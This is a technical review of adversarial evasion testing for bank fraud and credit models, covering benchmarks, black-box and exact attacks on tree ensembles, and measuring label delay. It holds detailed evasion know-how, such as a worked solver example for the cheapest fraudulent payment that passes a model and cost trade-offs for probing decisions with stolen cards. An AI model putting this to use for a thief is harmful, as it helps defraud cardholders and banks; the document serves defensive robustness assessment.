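|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories; no negative amounts or counts |
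| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula; account counts; valid terms |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories; ranges |

In the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues attacked a small neural network with ten steps of CAPGD. The budget of 0.1 lets each numerical field move by a tenth of its standard deviation. They averaged all results over three random seeds, so the counts have decimals.

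The experiment compared three protocols. Protocol A runs the attack without enforcing the rules. Protocol B runs the same attack and then discards the records that break them. Protocol C enforces the rules during the attack, either with repair alone (C1) or with repair and a mutability mask (C2). A feasible flip is an attacked record that obeys the rules and whose predicted class changed.

| | Lending Club PR-AUC | Lending Club feasible flips | IEEE-CIS PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS feasible flips |
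|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| A: no rules | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 |
| B: filter afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 |
| C1: repair | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| C2: repair and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

Protocols A and B are both misleading. On IEEE-CIS, the model appears to collapse under Protocol A, but none of the altered payments could exist. Repair alone finds 93.7 feasible flips, yet PR-AUC under Protocol B is exactly the same as with no attack, so a bank might wrongly conclude that its validity checks are enough protection. A filter only measures how many of a careless attacker's records would survive, so it can't show what an attacker who knows the rules would do.

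The figure of 3.7 is also an unfair measure of CAPGD. FraudBench calls its baseline unmodified CAPGD but runs it without enforcing any rules, whereas the published version penalises broken rules and repairs records at every step. The difference between 3.7 and 2,832.3 shows the value of features that CAPGD already had.

### Why the mask helps on one dataset and hurts on the other

Adding the mask raised the number of feasible flips on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it limits what the attacker can change. The attack fooled the model about as often as before, but a larger share of its flips were feasible. With repair alone, 73.2% were feasible, which implies about 2,830 flips in all. With the mask, all 2,832.3 were feasible. FraudBench's repair for Lending Club fixes only the instalment, so the unmasked attack could still break other rules, probably by changing fields such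 as the number of open accounts. The mask prevented the attack from changing those fields.

On IEEE-CIS, 47.4% of the flips were feasible with repair alone, or about 200 flips in total. With the mask, only 4.3 flips remained, all feasible, because the mask removed the fields that the attack depended on. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on. The Lending Club model relies on things the borrower states or chooses, while the IEEE-CIS model relies mostly on data the payer can't edit.

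A bank can run the attack with and without the mask to measure how much of the model's resistance comes from fields the attacker can't control. If most of it does, protecting the sources of those fields matters more than changing the model.

But 4.3 is probably too low for a persistent attacker. The mask treats every model input as either free or frozen, so it doesn't account for the aggregated features that a thief can shift by making more payments.

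### How far to trust the numbers

FraudBench uses a tenth of each dataset and keeps a fifth of that for testing, which comes to about 26,800 loans and 11,800 online payments. The 2,832.3 flips are therefore about 11% of the test loans, and the 93.7 flips are 0.8% of the test payments.

Some of the flips may also be useless to an attacker, because FraudBench counts a change of class in either direction. Its published procedure doesn't restrict the attack to bad loans, so it appears to alter good borrowers' records too, making them look worse. The PR-AUC of 0.105 on Lending Club supports this interpretation. Random ranking would score 0.20, and ranking every bad loan as safer than every good one would give the lowest possible score, about 0.11. The attack therefore reversed the ranking almost completely, which would be much harder if honest applicants' records were left unchanged, as they are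 in real life.

The Lending Club model was weak. Its PR-AUC of 0.308 isn't far above the 0.20 of random ranking, and predictions should be easier to flip when a model barely separates good loans from bad ones. A lender with a better model might see far fewer flips. Some of the flips may not be errors, because a borrower who asks for less money may really be less likely to default.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't measure cost, and they suggest replacing it with a monetary one, as Kireev and colleagues did. They also caution that three seeds may be too few for the rarest frauds. By the same arithmetic as above, the CCFD test set contains only about ten frauds, and the model's PR-AUC before any attack was 0.683 with a standard deviation of 0.189.

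For a bank, the most serious gap in FraudBench is how it handles time. It splits its records at random, so the model can train on payments made after the ones it is tested on. A fraud campaign that lasted a week would probably appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the model look better than it would on next month's payments. The benchmark also has no label delay, so its model is probably better at catching new fraud than a real bank's would be.

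### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) cover far more neural networks but less finance in *TabularBench*. They looked for public, real datasets with known relationships between fields and found five. Only Lending Club concerns money, and the others cover botnets, malware, phishing and intensive care. The benchmark uses CAA to attack more than 200 models built on five neural network designs. *TabAttackBench*, by He, Ouyang and colleagues, is another benchmark of attacks on tabular data.

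TabularBench avoids some of FraudBench's problems. It attacks only records from the class the model is meant to detect, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, and only those the model classified correctly before the attack. An infeasible record counts as a failed attack. The reported accuracy is therefore the share of bad cases that the model still catches.

On Lending Club, the five designs caught between 66.4% and 69.5% of bad loans before the attack, so a lender would have had little reason to prefer any one of them. Under attack, four caught between 0% and 7.9%, while the fifth, which learns to switch off less useful inputs, still caught 53.6%. TabularBench also supports FraudBench's main finding. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obeyed them, so a bank that chose its model by testing it with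 the first kind of attack could easily pick one that is vulnerable to the second.

Counting only the bad cases hides false alarms, so a model that flags almost everything can score well under attack and still be of little use. One phishing detector in TabularBench caught 99.5% of phishing addresses before the attack and 91.8% during it, but only 62.6% of the addresses it flagged were phishing. The dataset is half phishing and half legitimate, so the detector must have flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses.

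TabularBench also splits its Lending Club data at random and measures the size of an attack by distance instead of cost. Its largest omission for banks is that it doesn't test attacks on gradient-boosted trees. On unattacked data, XGBoost, a widely used version of these trees, ranked records better than all five neural network designs on four of the five datasets. MOEVA could be used to attack XGBoost, since it needs only the model's scores. FraudBench tests attacks on XGBoost using methods that need no gradients.

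## Testing evasion by attackers who see only the decision

The attacks in the previous section used the model's gradients or scores. A card thief usually sees only whether a payment is approved or declined. He can train a surrogate model and attack that first, submit many versions of one record to find where the decision changes, or learn from the outcomes of payments across many cards.

| Route | Real submissions | Data | Main cost | Most realistic for |
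|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate transfer | One per fraud | Labelled records like the bank's | The data | Someone with a leaked or old dataset |
| Boundary search | Hundreds or thousands per record in image research | One record that already passes | Cards lost to declines | Someone who can submit cheaply and often |
| Reinforcement learning | Hundreds or thousands across all cards | None | Cards lost while learning | A group with a large supply of cards |

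### Attacking a surrogate first

An attacker who refines a record against a surrogate model makes no trial payments, so declines matter less to him than the difficulty of getting data to train the surrogate. Lunghi and colleagues consider labelled fraud records extremely hard for outsiders to get, and Carminati and colleagues trained their surrogate on the target bank's older transfers.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested transfer on CCFD, an anonymised dataset of European card payments from 2013 that FraudBench also uses. Their surrogate was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They used the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues to change every input by 2.2, and the regression's recall fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave a random forest 36 altered records that the regression had misclassified,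 and the forest misclassified 34 of them (94%).

With only 36 records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. The 94% also counts only the records the attacker submitted. The regression had originally caught about 90 frauds, so the attacker got roughly 38% of those past the forest. An attacker who can discard failed attempts before submitting them cares about the 94%, but a bank estimating its losses needs both figures.

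The attacker in this experiment had two unrealistic advantages. Both models learned from the same training records, so the attacker effectively had the bank's own data. The attacker could also change all 30 inputs independently. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moves by 2.2 seconds, and any payer could make those two changes. The other 28 inputs are principal components, mixtures of the original fields that no payer can set separately.

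Recall stayed at 56% however large the change, which probably makes the attack look weaker than it is. Each further step lowers a logistic regression's fraud score by the same amount, so a large enough change should get every record through. Rounding is a more likely cause than the paper's suggestion that bigger changes push records too far from realistic values. When the predicted probability of fraud is very close to 1, the computed gradient can be exactly zero, and the attack then leaves the record unchanged.

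### Comparing the attack with random noise

Changing every input by 2.2 might fool a model whatever the direction of the changes. Fok and colleagues did not check this. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, use a control that does. They trained a small neural network to imitate each target model, ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent on the imitation, and submitted the altered records to the target. They also submitted versions in which every input had moved by a random amount between −ε and ε. The difference measures what the optimisation added:

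gap = evasion rate − random-noise rate.

One of the targets was TabICL, a tabular foundation model, meaning a pretrained model that classifies new rows using labelled example rows supplied with the query. On a set of network traffic records, the gap between the optimiser's evasion rate and that of noise was 0.351 when each input could move by 0.05 standard deviations. At 0.50 standard deviations, the optimiser's evasion rate was high, but the gap was only 0.006 because noise caused errors almost as often. Reporting only the evasion rate at that budget would have overstated the optimiser's effect.

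XGBoost gave a different result on a second traffic dataset. At 0.50, noise alone changed 26.1% of the model's correct predictions, while the attack changed 64.7%. The gap of 38.6 percentage points shows that optimisation clearly helped.

Even when the gap is small, the bank is still vulnerable if the noise rate is high, because an attacker can then succeed by varying records at random. Evaluators can use the control to explain why an attack worked, but they still need the evasion rate to measure how often it did.

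The noise control could also be stronger. Uniform noise moves an input by half the budget on average, while projected gradient descent tends to move it by the full budget. An assessor can add a second control that moves every input by exactly ε in a random direction, which might shrink some of the reported gaps.

Nassiri and colleagues also ran two checks that took little effort. Each target returned the same output when they resubmitted an unchanged record, and the surrogates agreed with the targets on about 98% to 99% of clean records. However, the team fitted the surrogates to the targets' probabilities, which a card thief doesn't see, and didn't enforce any feasibility rules.

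### Searching for the boundary

A decision-based attack searches for the smallest change that gets a flagged record past the model, and it needs no surrogate. It starts with the flagged record and another that passes, and repeatedly tests points between them to find where the decision changes. It then tries nearby points and moves along the boundary towards the flagged record.

Most research counts all of these queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that flagged queries cost far more, because they can get an account suspended. They propose

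cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost when the system flags it. On photographs, a well-known attack called HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach their target distance, and the model flagged 953 of them. RayS, which measures distance differently, needed 328, with 244 flagged.

If every decline costs the thief a €20 card, those searches would cost €19,060 and €4,880, while the item from the electronics shop brings him €100. A search might need fewer queries for a payment than for a photograph, because a payment has far fewer inputs, but the thief would profit only if it took fewer than five declines.

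A thief also has little need to find the smallest change that gets a payment approved, since his first approved payment is a success. Getting closer to the decision boundary helps him mainly when it earns him more, as with the payment amount. Suppose a simulated attacker knows that €20 passes and €900 fails, and looks for the highest amount that passes, to the nearest €10. Halving the range each time takes at most seven payments, but the bank may decline several. Raising the amount by €10 at a time risks only one decline but may take 87 payments. Debenedetti and colleagues use the same trade-off in their modified RayS attack, which cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones.

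In a payment system, the boundary also moves during the search, because each approved payment changes the card's aggregated features and a replacement card has a different history. An assessor who doesn't recompute those features after every simulated attempt gives the attacker a fixed boundary that he wouldn't have in practice. Boundary search is more plausible for someone who can submit records without losing anything, perhaps as another client of the same scoring service.

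*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded on 95.84% of records against XGBoost on a credit card approval dataset, with at most ten iterations per record. The attack can take far more than ten queries, though. By the paper's analysis, the final stage alone can take K · d queries, where d is the number of fields and K is the maximum number of updates per field. With 15 fields and ten updates each, that is 150 applications. The attack also ranks fields by SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction. Computing these values for the target requires access to the model or many more queries, so the result doesn't show what an outsider could do with ten applications.

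### Learning across many cards

Boundary search starts over with each record, while FRAUD-RLA, the attack by Lunghi and colleagues, applies what it learned from one card to the next. It divides a payment's inputs into those the attacker controls (x_c), such as the amount, those the attacker knows but can't change (x_k), such as fixed card details, and those the attacker can't see (x_u), such as the card's past payments. Each round has four steps.

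1. The attack reads the known features of the next card.
2. A small neural network converts them into a normal distribution over the controllable features, including how those features vary together.
3. The attack draws values from that distribution and submits the payment.
4. It receives a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a decline, and adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely.

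The adjustment uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the network changes at each update. Early payments vary widely, and later ones increasingly resemble those that worked.

Lunghi and colleagues attacked a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature in the most extreme 10% of training values. They used simulated payments, the 2013 European card data, and artificial clusters of points at three levels of difficulty. For comparison, they ran mimicry, an attack that draws the controllable features from a distribution fitted to genuine payments. Mimicry had access to data that FRAUD-RLA did not, and the table gives results for the best of several mimicry versions.

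| Data and target | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | Everything | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, forest | Payment fields only; card and shop history hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, network | Everything | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, network | Payment fields only; card and shop history hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
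| European cards, forest | Everything | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| European cards, forest | A quarter of features; half hidden | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| European cards, network | A quarter of features; half hidden | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The rows with hidden history are the closest to an ordinary card thief. Against the forest on simulated payments, the attack did barely better than mimicry, even after 4,000 attempts. About 18% of frauds would have passed that forest without any attack. The network had nearly the same recall on ordinary frauds, so a bank choosing between the two models by recall would have had no reason to prefer the forest. Yet 97% of the attack's payments got through the network. The attack must have found amounts and other payment details that the network accepts almost regardless of the card's history.

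Results on the artificial clusters were equally uneven. On the easiest set, when the attacker controlled a quarter of the features and half were hidden, FRAUD-RLA evaded the network 96% of the time and the forest 3% of the time. On the intermediate set, when the attacker controlled every feature, mimicry evaded the forest every time, while FRAUD-RLA did so only 53% of the time.

An attacker can lose money on early failures while he learns. At the earlier prices of €20 per attempt and €100 per approval, an attacker with full control of the simulated features would lose €1,500 on his first 300 payments against the forest, but would be €17,000 ahead by 1,000 payments. With the history hidden, he would profit from the start, but only by €4 per attempt over the first 300. A bank that blocks the pattern within a few hundred attempts could therefore stop the attacker with full control before he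 recovers his costs.

These figures don't carry over directly to a bank. Lunghi and colleagues balanced the classes, and the forest's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of legitimate payments. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, that would be roughly 40,000 false alarms per million payments. A bank would probably set a higher threshold for declining payments, which would let more fraud through. On the other hand, the attack handled no categorical fields and got immediate feedback. The hidden features were also new in each round, so thousands of attack payments never raised a shop's recent fraud rate. On the European card data, the researchers assigned principal components to the three groups at random, so "a quarter of features" doesn't correspond to any real thief's abilities.

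### When a weak attack makes trees look safe

Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with two methods that need no gradients. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that move the model's score in the attacker's favor. Because it needs the score, it suits an assessor better than a thief who sees only the decision. HopSkipJump needs only decisions. The table compares PR-AUC after each attack, run without feasibility rules, with the PR-AUC of random ranking.

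| Dataset | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 0.774 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 0.037 | 0.060 (two seeds) | 0.035 |
| Lending Club, loans | 0.179 | 0.185 (one seed) | 0.200 |
| Sparkov, simulated payments | 0.109 | Not reported | 0.006 |

On the CCFD data, XGBoost appears to withstand Square Attack but fails almost completely under HopSkipJump. The two attacks may not have had the same budget, because Square Attack could move each input by only 0.1 in standardised units, while Zeng and colleagues state no limit for HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump starts from a record that the model already misclassifies and then reduces its distance from the original. Without a limit on that distance, it can return a misclassified record for almost every input. The fall to 0.002 under HopSkipJump may therefore come partly or entirely from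 a larger budget.

The figure of 0.774 is still poor evidence of safety. Square Attack changed an average of 0.7 predictions in a test set of about 5,700 payments, so the search may have failed. Small changes often leave a tree model's score the same, which gives the search no information about which changes help. The same attack reduced XGBoost to roughly random ranking on IEEE-CIS, so tree models don't reliably withstand it. To compare the attacks fairly on CCFD, an assessor would measure how far HopSkipJump moved each record and count only those moved by no more than 0.1.

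Filtering out infeasible records also changed which model had the highest PR-AUC. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network led under Square Attack before filtering, at 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost. After filtering, XGBoost led by 0.548 to 0.432. Filtering doesn't test the models against an attacker who keeps every record feasible, and the benchmark didn't run a version of Square Attack with that constraint.

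### Finding the cheapest evasion of a tree model

If a decision-only attack fails, an exact attack can show whether the model is hard to fool or the search was weak. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) translates the trees into a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A solver then finds the smallest change that alters the decision. This requires the complete model, so an attacker who sees only the decision can't do it, but no method he uses on the same fields can succeed with a smaller change.

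For example, a model with two trees might decline a payment if the sum of their outputs is above 0. Tree A adds −1 if the amount is below €150 and +2 otherwise. Tree B adds +1.5 before 6 a.m. From 6 a.m. on, it adds −2 if the amount is below €100 and −0.5 otherwise. A payment of €180 at 3 a.m. scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the model declines it.

Each question gets a variable that is 1 if the answer is yes: p₁ for an amount below €100, p₂ for below €150 and p₃ for a time before 6 a.m. Each possible output of a tree gets a variable that is 1 if the payment reaches it, a₁ and a₂ for tree A and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for tree B, in the order above. The constraints are:

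- p₁ ≤ p₂, because an amount below €100 is also below €150
- a₁ = p₂ and a₁ + a₂ = 1, for tree A
- b₁ = p₃, b₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − b₃ and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1, for tree B
- −a₁ + 2a₂ + 1.5b₁ − 2b₂ − 0.5b₃ ≤ 0, so that the model approves the payment

If the thief loses a euro for every euro he takes off the amount and can change the time for free, the solver minimises 30.01p₂ + 50p₁. The solution is a payment of €149.99 at 6 a.m. or later, which scores −1.5 and costs him €30.01. Changing only the amount or only the time would fail.

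If no combination worked, the solver would prove that too. As *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out, the method accepts any linear cost, so an assessor can measure cost in money instead of distance. The method can also enforce many feasibility rules. For example, when the history is known, each euro added to the payment raises the 30-day total by one euro, and the assessor can add this relationship as a constraint.

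Computing time is the difficulty, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method solves it quickly for every model. Kantchelian and colleagues tested a model of 1,000 boosted trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. It was as accurate as a neural network but much easier to fool. After they hardened the model by adding altered images during training, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core computer. The hardened model was better at resisting changes to a few pixels, but a smaller total change could now fool it, and so could smaller changes spread over many pixels. A bank that hardens and tests a model against only one kind of change could miss such weaknesses.

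Current tools return one of three answers for each record: an evasion, a proof that none exists within the budget, or a timeout. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) speed up large batches by using the fact that successful attacks keep changing the same few features. Their method searches those features first and examines the rest only if it finds nothing. A failed first search doesn't prove that no evasion exists, because changing another feature might work. The method made searches 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster.

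*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides all possible inputs into regions that receive the same score, then estimates how many regions contain records whose score would change substantially if only certain chosen fields changed. An assessor could choose the fields a thief controls. The paper's 3,194 test cases used models with 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6, which is small for a production fraud model. The count also gives regions that no real payment enters the same weight as regions that contain many. For now, most banks will learn more from exact searches around a sample of real frauds.

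### A minimum test set

| Test | How to run it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged frauds | Submit each test fraud twice | Recall; whether the answers agree |
| Random variation | Draw feasible values for the fields the attacker controls, within the same limits as the other attacks | Approval rate, as the noise control |
| Mimicry | Draw those fields from about 1,000 genuine payments | Approval rate |
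| Surrogate transfer | Train a surrogate only on data the threat table allows | Approval rate per submission; share of all frauds that got through |
| Decision-only search | Cap the attempts and update aggregated features after each one | Approvals, declines and cards lost |
| Learning across cards | Run FRAUD-RLA or a similar attack | Profit after 300, 1,000 and 4,000 payments |
| Strongest search | Run MOEVA, and an exact search if the model uses trees | Evasions found, evasions ruled out, timeouts |

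All the attacks should use the same controllable fields and feasibility rules. As before, the attack success rate should cover only frauds the model originally caught, but the attacker's profit should also include the frauds it missed, because the attacker gains from those too.

Three hundred attempts are a reasonable minimum. At a pass rate of 20%, the card thief's break-even point, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. If randomly varied attempts pass at well above that rate, the bank knows that an unskilled thief can make money, and it can start on defences before running the slower tests. Timeouts in the exact search count as unresolved because a longer run on those records may still find an evasion.

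## Measuring how late, and how incomplete, the labels are

An evasion that works in testing will cost the bank money for as long as it works in production. How long it works depends largely on when the bank learns which payments were fraudulent. The assessor therefore needs to measure the label delay and estimate how many frauds never get a correct label.

### Where labels come from

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system based on the one their industrial partner uses. Some cardholders check their statements much later than others, and disputes take further time to handle. The system waits for a set period, such as a month, before it counts undisputed payments as genuine.

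*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) studies a bank-transfer model that predicts whether fraudsters will use a newly added payee account within 30 days. The bank identifies most fraudulent accounts within a few days, and after 30 days it labels all accounts with no identified fraud as genuine. Monthly retraining lengthens the delay, so an account added in September first affects the model in early November, roughly 32 to 61 days later.

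Labels arrive much more slowly in lending. A lender can't be certain that a borrower will repay a 36-month loan until three years have passed, so lenders usually label a loan by whether the borrower falls far behind, often by 90 days, in the first year or two. Even if the borrower never makes a payment, the loan then gets no label for about four months.

For malware, researchers often rely on the verdicts of antivirus products, which change as the products catch up with new threats. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most threats, and notes that labels may not settle for 20 or 30 days. In published work, researchers have waited from ten days to more than two years before using the labels. In network intrusion detection, an analyst usually has to decide whether an alert was a real attack,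 so the delay depends on how many alerts analysts can handle.

### Fast labels for alerts, slow labels for the rest

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a model ranks each day's authorised payments by risk. Investigators phone the cardholders about the riskiest ones and label those payments straight away. They also check the other recent payments on the same cards. The remaining payments stay unlabelled until someone disputes them or the waiting period ends.

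The fast labels therefore cover mainly payments that the current model flags. A successful evasion gets a low score and raises no alert, so the bank has to wait for the cardholder to complain. An investigator might find it while checking another payment on the card, but a thief who uses each card only once avoids that. When assessing evasion, the bank should measure the label delay on frauds that raised no alert. The average delay over all frauds will be shorter because it includes the ones the model caught.

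Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the fast labels and another on the slow ones, then combined their outputs. They found this particularly effective in experiments on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years. Their formal model assumes that every slow label takes the same number of days to arrive, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

Their model also scores payments after authorisation, so investigators can find out what happened to the ones it flags. Investigators lose that information when a model declines payments in real time.

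### Four ways to lose a label

In *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, Dhama (2026) follows 10,000 frauds through a card network that handles a million payments a month. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, although Dhama works at Mastercard. The last column adds a way for a bank to estimate each loss itself.

| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left | How to estimate the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
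| The bank declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 | Approve a small random sample of payments the model would decline |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 | Ask cardholders about a sample of undisputed payments |
| The report has not arrived by training time | 1,500 | 2,500 | Draw a delay curve from older payments |
| The label is wrong | About 200 | About 2,300 | Compare labels with the final outcomes of disputes |

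The true fraud rate in this example is 1%, but the bank sees a rate of about 0.24%.

Declined payments are a case of selective labels, because declining a payment prevents the bank from learning whether it was fraudulent. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. Fraud on approved payments can go unreported because the amount is small, the cardholder doesn't notice it, or the bank absorbs the loss without filing a report. Reports on cross-border payments often arrive late because the disputes pass through more institutions.

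Labels can be wrong in either direction. A bank may record a real fraud as a merchant's mistake, or a cardholder may dispute a purchase that he made and forgot. Dhama includes false disputes among the 200 wrong labels, but they don't belong in a count that starts with 10,000 real frauds. They add genuine payments labeled as fraud to the training data, so a bank should measure them separately. Dhama suggests that, among payments with an observed label, 5% to 15% of genuine payments may be labeled fraud and 3% to 8% of frauds may be labeled genuine, but cites no data for either range.

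The chance that a fraud has a label by training time is the product of three probabilities:

q = e · r · p

The probability that the bank approves the payment is e, the probability that someone then reports the fraud is r, and the probability that the report arrives in time is p. In the example, q = 0.60 × 0.667 × 0.625 = 0.25. After allowing for wrong labels, 23% of frauds have a correct label. All three probabilities vary with the payment and the issuing bank, and Dhama's method for recovering missing labels depends on estimating them separately.

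The funnel counts the unreported and late frauds as missing, but a bank that labels undisputed payments as legitimate may train on these frauds with that label. If it did so for all 3,500, its training data would contain more frauds labelled legitimate than frauds labelled correctly.

Missing labels also make the model's recall look higher than it is. The model stopped 4,000 of 10,000 frauds, so its recall is 40%. If the bank somehow knew that those 4,000 declines were correct, but counted only the 2,500 missed frauds it had heard about, it would calculate a recall of 62%.

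In the example, unreported frauds make up about 0.2% of undisputed payments, so asking 1,000 randomly chosen cardholders about one such payment each would uncover about two. The bank needs either a very large sample or one that oversamples suspicious payments, with the results weighted to correct for the oversampling.

Evasive frauds may be less likely to get a label than ordinary ones. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, builds this assumption into its simulated payments. Only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive variants receive one at roughly half the rate of standard ones. These rates are design choices, so they aren't evidence about real banks. But evaluation with such labels understates the performance of a model that is unusually good at catching evasive payments.

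*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) estimates a model's current performance by using the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.1 counts as one-tenth of a fraud until its label arrives. This recovered recall in some real datasets, but it only partly corrected precision and the share of legitimate cases that the model passes. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model's probabilities match the real fraud rates. The method is poorly suited to evasion, because a successful attack makes the model assign a low probability to a fraud.

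### Drawing a delay curve

A delay curve shows the share of eventual fraud reports that have arrived by a certain number of days after the payment. To draw one, the assessor picks a group of payments old enough for nearly all reports to have arrived, such as those made in one month at least six months ago. The assessor then counts the frauds reported within 7, 14, 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, and divides each count by the 180-day total. The delay should be measured from the payment until the training system can read the label, since a report held only in another department's database can't improve the model.

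These invented curves are for two segments of a bank's payments.

| Days since payment | Domestic | Cross-border |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 5% |
| 14 | 50% | 12% |
| 30 | 75% | 30% |
| 60 | 92% | 60% |
| 90 | 97% | 80% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that for payments made 30 days ago, the bank has received 300 domestic fraud reports and 60 cross-border ones. It should eventually expect 300/0.75 = 400 domestic reports and 60/0.30 = 200 cross-border ones. Cross-border fraud is therefore half the domestic total, although the reports received so far make it look like a fifth. Because some reports for recent months have yet to arrive, a chart of monthly fraud rates usually falls towards the right-hand edge even when fraud is steady, and a manager could easily mistake this for an improvement.

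A single curve for both segments would give the right total but only half the correct number of cross-border frauds. After 30 days, the two segments together have 360 of 600 expected reports, or 60%. Dividing each segment's count by 0.60 gives 500 domestic and 100 cross-border frauds, instead of 400 and 200.

Fraud types also need separate curves where the bank can distinguish them. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, points out that stolen cards, false disputes, invented borrowers and romance scams produce labels in different ways. A stolen card has a victim who may notice the charge, while an invented borrower has no real person behind it to complain.

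Averaging the delays of reports received so far on recent payments underestimates the true delay. Reports on last month's payments can't yet be more than about a month late, because the later ones haven't arrived. The bank also needs to save the date of every label change. If it overwrites "genuine" with "fraud" when a dispute comes in, it can't reconstruct what an earlier model would have been trained on.

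The curve helps the bank decide when to treat a label as mature. If the bank treated every label as mature after 30 days, it would miss a quarter of the domestic frauds that someone eventually reports and 70% of the cross-border ones. Waiting 90 days would reduce those shares to 3% and 20%.

To smooth a curve, Dhama suggests a Weibull function:

F(t) = F∞ · (1 − exp(−(λt)^β))

Here t is the time since the payment, F∞ is the share of labels that ever arrive, λ sets how quickly they arrive and β sets the shape. When β is 1, each label that will eventually arrive but hasn't yet has the same chance of arriving on any given day. The bank can't tell from a cohort of reported frauds how many went unreported, so it still has to estimate F∞ using a sample of undisputed payments.

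Small issuers may have too few frauds for a reliable curve. Dhama therefore pulls each issuer's estimate towards the network average, more strongly when the issuer has less data. In one example, a regional bank with 500 payments a month has a raw estimated reporting rate of 15%, the network average is 60%, and the adjusted estimate is 45%. The adjustment makes the estimate more stable, but if the bank really reports only 15% of its frauds, it also hides a weakness that an attacker could use. An assessor should therefore keep the raw counts as well.

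### Why slow segments attract attackers

Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, gives a mathematical argument that poor labels limit every fraud model. The argument uses regret, the extra loss a system suffers compared with the best decision rule in some chosen set. In the worst case, regret over T payments is at least

c · √( (KT + D) · log N / ((1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁)²) ).

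K is the number of possible actions, here three (approve, challenge or decline). D is the sum of all label delays, counted in payments that pass while the system waits. N measures the size of the set of rules. γ is the average rate of unreported labels, δ is the average decline rate, and the two ε terms are the rates of wrong labels in each direction. The constant c is positive but has no stated value.

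Delay dominates the first bracket at a large bank. With a million payments a day and a 30-day delay, each label adds 30 million to D, while each payment adds 3 to KT. The bound then grows with the square root of the delay, so reducing the average delay from 40 days to 10 would halve the bound.

A bank can't use the bound to predict how many frauds to expect, because c is unknown and the bound applies to the worst possible environment. Dhama also says the bound doesn't show that any real system is near the limit. The formula doesn't establish Dhama's claim that better reporting can help more than a more complex model, which Dhama bases on N appearing only inside a logarithm. Regret compares a system with the best rule in its own set, and a larger set may contain a much better rule, which would reduce fraud even if regret rose slightly.

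The argument about uneven labels is more useful to an assessor. Dhama shows that the bound depends on the average of 1/q, so variation in q between segments raises it. If half of a bank's payments have a q of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average q is 0.5, but the bound is 67% higher than if every payment had a q of 0.5.

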